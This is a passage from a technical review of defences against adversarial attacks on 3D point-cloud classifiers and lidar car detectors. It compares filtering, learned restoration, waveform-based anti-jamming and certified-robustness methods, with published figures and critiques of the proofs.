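The filters performed much worse in other results from 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, ran ten attacks on DGCNN. On computer-made shapes, the attacks succeeded 89% to 98% of the time against outlier removal and 80% to 90% against DUP-Net. On scans of real objects, they succeeded 90% to 99% and 71% to 86% of the time, respectively. Ma and colleagues' attack reached 97.9% against outlier removal on the computer-made shapes, but several attacks not built for the filter came within a percentage point or two.

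Tang and colleagues tested some of the same attacks on the same classifier and the same computer-made shapes. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. Without a defence, all four succeeded at least 96% of the time in both studies.

| Attack on DGCNN | Outlier removal, Tang and colleagues | Outlier removal, Chen and colleagues | DUP-Net, Tang and colleagues | DUP-Net, Chen and colleagues |
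|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 43% | 89% | 39% | 80% |
| GeoA³ | 45% | 97% | 54% | 88% |
| SI-Adv | 72% | 96% | 69% | 90% |
| HiT-Adv | 70% | 94% | 86% | 88% |

The gap is most likely due to differences in the attacks' settings, though the filter settings may differ too. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake leaves the object barely across the boundary between two classes, so deleting a few points can restore the correct class. If the attack continues past that boundary, the mistake is harder to undo. An attack's success rate without a defence is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate against a filter.

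DUP-Net itself may cause some of the errors counted as successful attacks against it. Zhou and colleagues had already found that it lowered DGCNN's accuracy on transferred attacks that otherwise barely affected DGCNN. In Tang and colleagues' tests, one attack on DGCNN succeeded 36% of the time after outlier removal alone and 86% of the time after DUP-Net, which also upsamples the point cloud, so the upsampling seems to have added errors.

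## Can a learned model restore an attacked point cloud?

On single objects, learned restorers often raise a classifier's accuracy from near zero to within a few points of its accuracy on clean data. This evidence covers only classifiers, not lidar detectors, and most of it comes from attacks that were not designed to get past the restorer. Another kind of network, which processes the lidar's raw signal, has restored detection under a jamming laser that had blinded the sensor.

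### Moving points back to a surface

Outlier removal only deletes points, and DUP-Net adds new ones close to those that remain, so neither can replace a missing part. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) uses networks that have learned the shapes of whole objects. After outlier removal, an encoder compresses the cloud into a code z that describes the overall shape. A second network, f(z, x), estimates the probability that a location x lies inside the object. The surface is wherever this probability equals a threshold τ, which the paper sets to 0.2.

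The method then moves the points in 200 small steps to reduce

Σᵢ CE(f(z, xᵢ), τ) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / h²)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when f equals τ, so the first term pulls points onto the surface. The second term pushes bunched points apart, with j running over the five nearest neighbours of point i. With h = 0.03, it favours a spacing of h/√2, or about 0.02 on an object scaled to a radius of 1. The weight λ balances the two terms.

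Wu and colleagues also tried rebuilding the whole surface and sampling new points from it. This worked less well because the networks miss thin parts. In one case, moving the original points kept a chair's legs, but the rebuilt chair had none, and PointNet classified it as a monitor.

When an attack removed 200 of an object's 1,024 points, PointNet's accuracy was 40.2% without a defence, 46.9% with DUP-Net and 64.6% with IF-Defense. Against an attack that mostly slides points along the surface, IF-Defense raised accuracy from 8.5% to 87.0%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point when the classifiers had also trained on restored objects, but by up to 5 points without that training.

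Wu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which distorts the code z and pushes points off the surface. It left four classifiers with 60% to 66% accuracy. A stronger attack probably exists, because this one is designed to spoil the restored shape rather than to cause a wrong label directly.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to clean shapes in many small steps, and the network learns to predict the noise so that the program can subtract it. To clean an attacked cloud, a developer first adds some noise and then lets the network remove it. If x is the clean cloud and δ contains the attacker's shifts, the noisy cloud is

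x_t = √α · x + √α · δ + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. Suppose the shifts are at most 0.05 and α is 0.99. The shifts hardly shrink, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and drowns out their pattern. As the network removes the noise, the points settle into a shape like those in its training data. More noise destroys larger attacks, but it also destroys more of the object's own detail.

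In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) added 10 of a possible 200 steps of noise. They tested six classifiers on ModelNet40, the set of computer-made shapes, with points shifted by up to 0.05 on objects scaled to fit a cube 2 units wide. For a car 3.9 metres long, that is about 10 cm, the same limit as in the detector tests. With this defence, accuracy under attack averaged about 76%, whereas most attacks cut the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. Accuracy on clean data fell by an average of 4.9 points.

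PointDP also withstood attacks that took it into account. Under one that followed approximate gradients through the diffusion model, accuracy was 71% to 79%, depending on the classifier and the type of limit on the attack. Under another that used no gradients, DGCNN with PointDP kept 74.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained DGCNN fell to 5.4%. A gradient attack had overstated the adversarially trained model's robustness, leaving it at 67.4%.

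These tests still missed the worst case. On PointNet, the gradient attack through PointDP left accuracy at 77.1%, but an older attack computed on the classifier alone lowered it to 69.7%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the older attack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP relies partly on making gradients hard to follow and that a stronger attack could break it. PointDP also has no proof of robustness, although random noise can be the basis for one.

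The right amount of noise depends on the attack, which a defender doesn't know in advance. In *Ada3Diff*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) estimate this amount from how rough the object's surface looks. They fit a plane through each point and its nearest neighbours, measure how far the point lies from the plane, and average these distances over the object. The rougher the object is compared with clean ones, the more noise they add, up to 20 steps. They repeat the whole process four times.

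On the classifier CurveNet, Ada3Diff raised accuracy from 0% to 85.4% under AOF, an attack that causes large distortions, while IF-Defense reached 47.3%. Most of Ada3Diff's gain came from the diffusion model itself, since a version that always used 20 steps reached 83.6%. Ada3Diff helped little against attacks that remove points. It raised accuracy from 75.2% to 78.1%, and simple outlier removal raised it slightly more.

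Ada3Diff scored 72.8% under an adaptive attack with 100 steps. IF-Defense scored 32.0% under the same attack, even though Zhang and colleagues seem to have computed it for Ada3Diff alone. They note that their gradients were approximate and that the attack could be improved.

Both approaches are slow. On the same type of graphics card, IF-Defense took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds per object, and Ada3Diff's diffusion took 0.7 seconds with 5 steps and 2.8 seconds with 20.

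### Filtering out the attack

Two methods from 2026 work on the attacker's shifts more directly. *PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attack meant to go unnoticed has to look like fine surface noise. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the coordinates as signals on the resulting graph. A signal h is smooth, or low-frequency, if the sum of (hᵢ − hⱼ)² over all linked pairs is small, and high-frequency if neighbouring points jump in opposite directions.

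To measure how noticeable a change is, they use the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. For shifts Δ whose lowest frequency is λ, they derive the bound

distance ≤ C · ‖Δ‖ / √λ

where C is a constant. For a given total size of shift, a higher frequency therefore allows a smaller distance. When Li and colleagues added equally large changes in ten frequency bands, the distance did fall as the frequency rose.

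PWAVEP then works as follows:

1. It computes graph wavelets, which measure how strongly the coordinates vary around each point at several scales.
2. It scores each point by how strongly the fine-scale wavelets affect the classifier's error, and adds a score for unusual spacing.
3. It deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores.
4. For the next 9%, it sets the most influential fine-scale wavelet to zero and rebuilds the coordinates, which smooths out the local bump.

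The method needs no training but does need the classifier's gradients. Over five attacks on ModelNet40, it raised PointNet's average accuracy from 1.1% to 76.6% and DGCNN's from 0.3% to 79.1%. On ShapeNet, another set of computer-made shapes, PointNet's average rose from 2.3% to 91.7%. Accuracy on clean data fell by about 1 percentage point. Li and colleagues give no running time in seconds, but the computation for the wavelet step grows roughly in proportion to the number of points.

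Much of the gain comes from smoothing alone. A simple filter that removed all high frequencies brought PointNet to 71.9% on average and DGCNN to 76.5%.

The attackers in these tests had full access to the classifier but did not take PWAVEP into account. An attacker who did could put the shifts into low frequencies and accept a more visible change. The AOF attack already uses the low-frequency part of the shape, but it was not among the five tested. Someone injecting a false car doesn't need subtle changes, because no person inspects the point cloud.

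In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict a counter-shift for each point. Adding these 3D shifts, C, to an attacked cloud X′ gives the restored cloud X′ + C. The network computes each shift from the point's nearest neighbours and a summary of the whole object. It learns from pairs of clean and attacked objects, with a loss that combines the classifier's error, the distance from each restored point to the nearest clean one, and the difference between the classifier's internal features for the two objects.

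Like hybrid adversarial training, APC learns from several attacks at once. A version trained on one attack scored 86.2% against that attack on ModelNet40 but 74.8% against others. The final version was trained on three kinds of attack, including point removal, and raised average accuracy over eleven attacks from 6.0% to 84.7% for PointNet and from 14.6% to 83.4% for DGCNN. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, average accuracy over seven attacks rose from 9.4% to 76.1% for PointNet and from 17.4% to 81.9% for DGCNN. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on ModelNet40 and barely changed on ScanObjectNN.

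The table compares the two methods on the ModelNet40 attacks they have in common. Each entry gives accuracy before and after restoration.

| Attack | PointNet, PWAVEP | PointNet, APC | DGCNN, PWAVEP | DGCNN, APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-Adv | 5.3% → 66.5% | 0.9% → 85.9% | 1.3% → 77.0% | 19.7% → 87.4% |
| SI-Adv | 0.0% → 75.5% | 0.0% → 85.0% | 0.2% → 74.5% | 0.9% → 82.4% |
| GeoA³ | 0.0% → 80.2% | 0.0% → 83.3% | 0.0% → 74.5% | 0.0% → 83.9% |

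APC does better throughout, but it was trained on HiT-Adv, and the different starting figures suggest that the attack settings differed. Jung and colleagues measured APC at 0.002 seconds per object, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense.

They describe their white-box tests as the upper bound of attack strength, but the attackers in those tests knew only the classifier. They report no attack on APC and the classifier together. Such an attack should be fairly easy to build, because APC is an ordinary network and gradients pass through it. Only the outlier removal before it blocks gradients, and the search that defeated DUP-Net already got around that filter. Until someone runs this test, the older diffusion methods have lower scores but better evidence of robustness than either method from 2026.

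### From one object to a road

All of these methods receive one object, cut out of its surroundings and scaled to a standard size. In a road scene, something has to find the objects first. If the detector does this, a car hidden by the attack never reaches the restorer. The alternative is to restore the whole scene at once, which means processing about 120,000 points in KITTI instead of 1,024.

The nuScenes lidar completes a turn every 50 milliseconds, which rules out the slow methods. Even APC would need about 230 milliseconds if it processed a KITTI cloud as 117 batches of 1,024 points, one after another. But a graphics card can process many batches in parallel, so speed may not be the main obstacle for APC.

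Uneven density is harder to deal with. PWAVEP's spacing score is the squared difference between a point's average distance to its neighbours and the average for the whole cloud. In the earlier example, the distant pedestrian's points are 17 cm apart in a cloud with an average of 5 cm, so each scores 12² = 144. A false point in a tight cluster can score at most 5² = 25, however close its neighbours are. The method would delete about 1,200 points from a KITTI cloud, enough to erase several distant people, and the spacing score would make points from a dense false car less likely to be deleted. The other part of the score depends on gradients, which are unreliable in voxel detectors.

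Ada3Diff's roughness test has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues note that clean objects with strongly curved or closely spaced surfaces also score as distorted. A hedge or a group of pedestrians would probably receive the most noise, even in an unattacked scan.

A restoration model with a strong learned prior about shapes can also add parts that are missing from its input. IF-Defense extended the front of an aeroplane whose nose an attacker had removed, and it put back a table's missing leg. This is useful if the object is real, but the same process might complete 60 false points into a convincing car, because the spoofed clusters that fooled detectors imitated cars mostly hidden behind something else. The model could also smooth away a real object that is rare in the training data, such as debris on the road.

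When Jung and colleagues ran IF-Defense on real scans from ScanObjectNN, PointNet's accuracy on clean objects dropped from 80.4% to 43.3%. IF-Defense's networks were originally trained on complete, computer-made shapes, while the scans have noise and missing parts, so it probably pulled real objects towards the wrong shapes. APC avoided this loss after training on the scans. A version for lidar would likewise need pairs of clean and attacked road scenes. It would also need to place surfaces accurately, because a detector, unlike a classifier, is scored on where it puts the box.

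### Recovering a scene from the raw signal

Outlier filters remove some of the noise from a jammed point cloud but cannot restore lost objects, because the true distances are no longer in the data. Those distances may still be in the signal from which the lidar computed the points.

After each laser pulse, the receiver records how much light arrives over time, a record called the full waveform. An echo after t seconds comes from a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so a car 30 metres away produces a peak after 200 nanoseconds. The lidar usually keeps the strongest peak, turns it into a point and discards the rest. Under jamming, the strongest peak is nearly always one of the attacker's pulses, so the lidar discards the car's echo, even though it is still in the waveform as a weaker peak.

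Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, use a second clue, the timing of pulses across receivers, to separate real echoes from the attacker's pulses. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once; three commercial models fire 8, 16 and 32. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same pulses at the same times, while real echoes arrive at different times because each laser hits something at a different distance.

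The network PULSAR-Net divides each waveform into 800 time slots and labels each slot as background, real echo or attack pulse. It compares slots along the waveform and across neighbouring directions. The system then blanks out the attack pulses and takes the highest remaining peak as the point.

Public datasets do not include waveforms, so Yoshida and colleagues simulated them from KITTI and nuScenes clouds. They turned each point back into a pulse and added attack pulses about every 100 nanoseconds, with random strength and timing, over the 90 degrees in front of the car. Under attack, on nuScenes with five lasers firing at once, only 3.4% of points in that area were within half a metre of their true position. PULSAR-Net raised this to 86.1%. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms reached only 38.3%, because it left some attack pulses in place and weakened the real echoes.

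With PULSAR-Net, PointPillars' mAP in the jammed area rose from 0 to 63.3, compared with 69.9 without an attack. CenterPoint recovered less, reaching 58.7 compared with 72.7 without an attack. Without simultaneous lasers, PULSAR-Net still put 68% of points in the right place, but PointPillars scored only 0.9. The share of recovered points is therefore a poor guide to detection performance, because the remaining false points can ruin detection.

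The team then tested PULSAR-Net, which had trained only on simulated nuScenes data, against a real jamming laser. The target lidar, which the team built with a major supplier to output full waveforms, fires 96 lasers at once. The table shows mAP in four stationary and three driving scenarios.

| Detector | Stationary, no attack | Stationary, jammed | Stationary, restored | Driving, jammed | Driving, restored |
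|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 53.8 |

With CenterPoint, restoration recovered 92% of the vehicles that jamming had erased in the stationary scenarios and 73% in the driving ones. A box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.4, a much looser threshold than the 0.7 KITTI uses for cars. The driving scenarios have no attack-free baseline because the team could not repeat the same drive with the attacking laser off. The top speed was 30.5 km/h, so the results do not cover motorway driving.

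PULSAR-Net processes about 32 sweeps a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a car. Access to the data is a bigger obstacle, because lidars normally discard the waveform before any other computer can read it. Yoshida and colleagues also expect a separate program to detect the jamming and switch PULSAR-Net on. They did not analyse how often the restored driving scenes contained false objects, although false detections lower the mAP.

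The method assumes that an attacker cannot send different pulses to different receivers. Yoshida and colleagues argue that doing so would require aiming several beams, each less than a millimetre wide, at a moving sensor, perhaps from 100 metres away. A stronger laser may be a simpler way around the defence. The simulation adds the attacker's light to the real echo, which is realistic only if the receiver can register both. If the laser saturates the receiver, the echo leaves no trace in the waveform, so no network can recover it.

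## What can adding random noise guarantee?

A classifier that votes over many randomly shifted copies of a point cloud comes with a proof that small movements of the points cannot change its answer. Under favourable assumptions, an attacker could move each of the 300 points on a car by about 3 cm without changing the label. But the proof doesn't hold if the attacker can move even one point anywhere in the scene, or can add or remove points.

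### How the proof works

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify a point cloud, g adds random noise to every coordinate of every point, runs f on the result and repeats this many times. It then returns the label that f returned most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of the coordinates move by less than σ.

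Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large an attack this method can withstand. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common label, A, on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. The answer of g stays the same under any change to the input that is shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

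Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on images. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) states the same result for a cloud of N points, where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move.

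The proof runs as follows:

1. A cloud of N points has 3N coordinates, so it is one position in a space with 3N dimensions. Its noisy copies form a round swarm centred on that position. An attack of length d moves the centre by d but leaves the swarm's shape unchanged.
2. Nothing is known about f except p_A and p_B, so the proof considers the worst f that fits them, the one that returns A least often once the swarm has moved.
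3. A result from statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, identifies this f. It returns A only for those copies that are most typical of the old swarm compared with the new one. For two normal swarms of equal width, this depends only on how far a copy lies along the line joining the centres, so the boundary of label A is flat and at right angles to that line.
4. A share p_A of the old swarm lies on A's side, which puts the boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the old centre.
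5. The new centre is closer to the boundary by d, so f returns A with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).
6. The same reasoning gives the runner-up a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ).
7. A stays ahead while the probability in step 5 is larger than the one in step 6, which is true whenever d is less than R.

Suppose σ is 25 cm, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58 m. After an attack of length 0.5 m, the model still assigns at least 63% of the noisy copies to A and at most 37% to the runner-up. At 0.58 m, A and the runner-up could be tied.

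Cohen and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing a radius larger than R requires more information about f than these two probabilities. The classifier with the flat boundary is consistent with both probabilities, and its smoothed answer changes just beyond R.

On the other hand, the proof assumes nothing about how f works. Sorting points into voxels can make gradient attacks unreliable, but it doesn't weaken the proof as long as the noise is added first.

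### The cost of estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound for p_A with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f returns A on all 100,000 copies, one can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993 at this confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise.

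More noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. The share of images both correctly classified and certified was 49% at a radius of 0.5 with the lower noise, and 12% at a radius of 3 with the higher noise. These results depended on training f on noisy images, because an ordinary network is not trained on such inputs.

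Certificates take far too long to compute while the car is driving. At PointPillars' speed of 62 clouds a second, processing 100,000 copies of one sweep would take about 27 minutes. Developers could compute certificates for a test set in advance and use fewer copies on the road. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the system abstain more often by bringing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius.

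### What the radius means for a lidar

The radius R limits the combined movement of all the points, so the limit for each point shrinks as more of them move. If n points move equally far, the limit for each is R/√n. The table shows this limit for the radius of 0.58 m.

| Points that move | Certified distance for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58 cm |
| 10 | 18 cm |
| 300 (a car) | 3.4 cm |
| 100,000 (a scene) | 1.8 mm |

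By this measure, the attack that shifts every point in a KITTI cloud by up to 10 cm has a length of up to 35 m, about 60 times the certified radius.

Even 0.58 m may be optimistic. Noise of 25 cm would push many points out of a pillar 16 cm wide and blur a pedestrian beyond recognition, so a network might not return the right label on 99% of the copies. The theorem also covers only labels, and certifying the position of a box requires a different method based on medians.

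Results on real networks are more modest. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) tested smoothed PointNet classifiers on ModelNet40, with each object scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. At that scale, one unit is about 2.2 m for a typical car. The table shows certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1, and how far each point on such a car could move within that radius if all the points moved equally far.

| Points per object | Certified accuracy | Distance for each point on a car |
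|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.9% | 5.6 cm |
| 64 | 70.8% | 2.8 cm |
| 256 | 77.3% | 1.4 cm |

Certified accuracy rises with the number of points because a denser object stays recognisable under noise, but the protection for each point falls. *3DeformRS* reports average certified radii of only 0.05 to 0.10 for four classifiers on objects with 1,024 points, which is at best a shift of 0.003 units per point.

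Schuchardt and Günnemann found a way to extend the guarantee without adding noise. If a classifier ignores an object's position, moving all the object's points together doesn't help an attacker, so their method subtracts the average movement before measuring the length of the attack. If the classifier ignores rotation, the method first undoes the best-fitting rotation. This helps little with a detector, which has to report both position and heading.

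### Why it does not limit the number of points

Liu and colleagues, who developed the voting defence PointGuard, converted the radius into a number of points that an attacker could move anywhere. Their ModelNet40 objects fit in a cube 2 units wide, so a point can move at most the length of the diagonal, 2√3 or 3.46 units. If r points all move that far, the attack has a length of 3.46√r. A radius R therefore covers

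r = ⌊R² / 3.46²⌋

points, where the brackets mean rounding down. With σ = 0.5 and the same probabilities as before, R is 1.16 and R²/3.46² is 0.11, which rounds down to zero. The certificate doesn't cover even one point that can move freely.

More samples would hardly help. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would be 1.9 and the result 0.3, which still rounds down to zero points. Covering a single point would require a σ of at least 0.9, and noise that strong would scatter an object across most of the cube.

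Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When an attacker could change 30 points arbitrarily, smoothing with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 0%, while PointGuard, which votes over small random subsets of the points, reached 69.7%.

Distances in a road scene are much larger. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same result, σ would have to be about 8 m for the guarantee to cover one point that moves 30 m, and about 25 m for it to cover ten such points. Either amount of noise would make any car unrecognisable.

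If the attacker adds or removes points, the proof fails at its first step. A cloud of 300 points has 900 coordinates, and one with an extra point has 903. Because the two clouds lie in different spaces, the distance d between them is undefined and their noisy copies can't be compared. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and real security, likewise describes the guarantee as protection against additive perturbations, which change an input's values but not its size.

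Padding every cloud to the same size with dummy points at a fixed place would rarely extend the certificate to added points. Adding a false point would then count as moving a dummy, usually by several metres, which is far more than the certificate covers.

### Noise on angles instead of points

Rotating an object moves all its points at once, so a guarantee that limits their combined movement covers only tiny rotations. Chu and colleagues avoid this by adding the noise to the angle. Their classifier rotates the object by many random angles and returns the most common label.

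This works because rotations about a fixed axis add up. If φ(x, α) is the object x rotated by the angle α, then

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β)

An attacker's rotation therefore shifts the centre of the random angles, and the theorem applies to one angle instead of 3N coordinates. With σ = 10° and the same probabilities as before, R is 23°. Rotating 300 points that lie 1 m from the axis by 23° moves each by about 40 cm, a combined length of 7 m, which is 12 times the radius in the earlier example. But the certificate covers only rotations, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who moves the points separately, however slightly.

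The same method works for shearing, which slants an object, and twisting, which rotates each point by an angle proportional to its height. It doesn't work directly for rotations about arbitrary axes, whose angles don't simply add up, or for tapering, which makes an object narrower or wider towards the top. For these, Chu and colleagues add ordinary noise to the points and compute a certificate at each value on a grid of angles or degrees of tapering. They show that any value between two grid values moves the cloud by less than the certified radius. Nine grid values are enough for an object with 64 points, tapering of up to 0.2 in either direction, and a certified radius of 0.1 at every grid value.

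On ModelNet40, certified accuracy was 81.3% for all rotations about the vertical axis. It was 69.2% for rotations of up to 10° about any axis and 55.5% for up to 15°.

Pérez and colleagues use the same idea but draw rotation angles uniformly from a range of ±λ. Their certificate then covers angles up to

λ · (p_A − p_B)

so it can never exceed the range of the noise. With λ = 30° and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it covers 29.4°.

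The certified radii depended heavily on training. PointNet's average certified radius for rotations about the vertical axis was 151° on ModelNet40, where its training included such rotations, and 17° on ScanObjectNN, where it did not. CurveNet, trained without rotations on either dataset, averaged 44° and 29°. In a separate test with two other classifiers, training on rotated, shifted or twisted objects made certificates larger and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

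These averages somewhat overstate what a single smoothed classifier, which has one fixed noise level, would achieve. Pérez and colleagues tried several noise levels and kept the largest radius for each object.

Chu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause such changes by tampering with a sensor's position or orientation. But an unchanged output would be wrong for a detector, because its boxes should turn with the scene. These transformations also keep the number of points the same, whereas spoofing equipment adds and removes points.

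### Checking the network directly

A certificate can also come from the network's own calculations, without any noise. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, built a tool called 3DCertify that does this in three steps:

1. It calculates upper and lower limits for every coordinate over the whole range of an attack, such as all rotations between −3° and 3°.
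2. It passes these limits through the network layer by layer, widening them where necessary so that they always contain every possible value.
3. It checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label.

If the check succeeds, the original network is certain to give the same answer throughout the range, with no sampling error. The network may still be robust if the check fails, because the limits may have become too wide to prove it.

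The table compares certified accuracy on ModelNet40 objects with 64 points, as Chu and colleagues report it. They calculated the 3DCertify figures from Lorenz and colleagues' results.

| Change | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis, up to 60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation about all three axes, up to 5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Twisting, up to 20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Tapering, up to 0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |

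Some of the difference may come from training, since Chu and colleagues trained their networks separately for each kind of change. Pérez and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using Lorenz and colleagues' networks. For rotations of up to 3° about the vertical axis, 3DCertify certified 97.5% of correctly classified objects with 16 points but only 37.1% of those with 1,024. Smoothing certified 98.8% and 100%, respectively.

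The drop comes mainly from PointNet's pooling layer, which keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points. Tight limits on that maximum are harder to find when there are more points. 3DCertify is also slow. On the same processor, it took about 13,000 seconds for a 1° rotation and 89,000 for 10°, while smoothing took about 40 seconds for each noise level.

Direct checking does better against small shifts of every point, the kind of attack that harmed PointPillars most. Lorenz and colleagues allowed each coordinate of each point to move by 0.01 units, or about 2.2 cm on a car. They could certify no objects when the model had ordinary training. With adversarial training, they could certify 22.2% of the correctly classified objects with 64 points, but only 3.2% of those with 256.

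They then used provable training, which minimises the error over the calculated limits instead of on one attacked example. This certified 91.4% of the correctly classified objects with 64 points and 84.7% of those with 256. It lowered clean accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6% with 64 points and from 86.1% to 79.1% with 256. About 67% of all objects with 256 points were therefore both correctly classified and certified.

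To cover the same shifts on 256 points, a smoothing certificate would need a radius of 0.28, nearly three times the 0.1 at which Chu and colleagues certified 77.3%. On objects with 2,048 points, provable training reached a clean accuracy of 77.4% and certified 94.9% of the objects it classified correctly.

All these results are for a simplified PointNet without the small subnetworks that align an object before the network classifies it. *3DVerifier* (2022) can check the complete network and is much faster on large networks. A similar check for a lidar detector would have to account for points that cross voxel boundaries and for the filter that deletes overlapping boxes.

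### Splitting the cloud by frequency

A more recent method, FreqCert, replaces the noise with a vote over parts of the cloud. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, designed it for the same kind of attack as Gaussian smoothing, one that moves points by a limited combined distance. It works in four steps:

1. It builds the same kind of neighbour graph as PWAVEP and calculates 128 wave patterns on it, starting with the lowest frequencies.
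2. It finds the pattern that is strongest at each point and uses the pattern's number as the point's frequency.
3. It divides the frequencies into 32 bands and draws 128 points for each band, favouring points whose frequency is close to the band's centre. A point can belong to several of these slices.
4. A classifier labels each slice, and the most common label wins.

The idea behind the certificate is that a small movement rarely changes a point's frequency, so it rarely puts the point in a different slice. With 32 slices, the vote can survive changes in 15. If no point belongs to more than κ slices, up to p = ⌊15/κ⌋ points can change slices safely. The stated radius is

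R* = (Δλ · √K / 8) · √(g₁² + … + g₍p+1₎²)

where K is the number of patterns, 128, and Δλ measures how clearly neighbouring frequencies are separated. The values g₁ to g₍p+1₎ are the smallest margins of any points, and a point's margin is meant to measure how far its frequency is from switching bands.

On ModelNet40, Zhou, Wang and Chen report certifying objects up to a radius of about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for Gaussian smoothing. Under a standard gradient attack of length 1.0, accuracy stayed above 70%. An attack designed around the slices might reduce accuracy further.

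The certified figures are not reliable because the proof limits how many points change slices but doesn't account for how points that move within a slice affect the classifier. An attacker could move every point slightly while keeping it in the same slice. All 32 slices would then contain altered coordinates and all 32 labels could change, but the proof would count none of the slices as affected.

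The algebra also contains two errors. One step assumes that 2x + x² is smaller than x/2 for small positive x, which is never true. The derivation of R* also wrongly moves √K from the denominator to the numerator, which makes the radius 64 times too large for K = 128. Correcting only this second error would reduce the radius from 0.12 to about 0.002, and the gap in the proof would remain.

The comparison with Gaussian smoothing is weak as well. With σ = 0.5, a radius of at most 0.02 means that the top label's guaranteed share of the noisy copies was at most about 52% for every object. The network evidently could not cope with that much noise, perhaps because it had not been trained on noisy objects. Three years before FreqCert, Chu and colleagues had certified 77.3% of objects at a radius of 0.1, with a proof that does hold. Zhou, Wang and Chen nevertheless describe FreqCert as, to their knowledge,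 the first certification method for such continuous shifts of a point cloud.

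## How does voting over subsets of points produce a guarantee?

A classifier can label many small subsets of an object's points and return the most common label. An attacker who changes a few points affects only the subsets that contain them, so the result stays the same if the majority is large enough. For an object with 2,048 points and an 80% majority, this guarantee covers 44 points moved to any position, whereas a guarantee based on Gaussian noise could not cover even one. Voting this way reduces accuracy somewhat, because an object is harder to recognise from a handful of points.

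Attacks on a few points are worth guarding against. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate from moving a small set of points chosen for their combined effect.

### Most small subsets miss the attack

PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, draws k points at random from the cloud, runs a classifier on them, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label with the most votes.

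Suppose an attacker alters 30 of an object's 2,048 points. A random subset of 16 points has a 79% chance of containing no altered points. For a subset of 256 points, the chance is less than 2%.

In general, if an attacker alters r of n points, the share of subsets that contain none of them is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. This is close to (1 − r/n)^k.

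If a subset contains no altered point, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before the attack and gives the same label. The proof assumes nothing about the other subsets, so it has to allow for the worst. Let p_A be the share of subsets that vote for the winning label A before the attack, and p_B the share that vote for the runner-up B. The condition for A to stay ahead depends on what the attacker does:

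- **Modified points.** A share 1 − q of the subsets changes. In the worst case, all of these voted for A before and vote for B afterwards, which reduces A's lead by twice their share. A is safe if 2(1 − q) < p_A − p_B.
- **Deleted points.** The subsets that contained the deleted points no longer exist. At worst, all of them had voted for A, but B gains no votes from their disappearance. A is safe if 1 − q < p_A − p_B.
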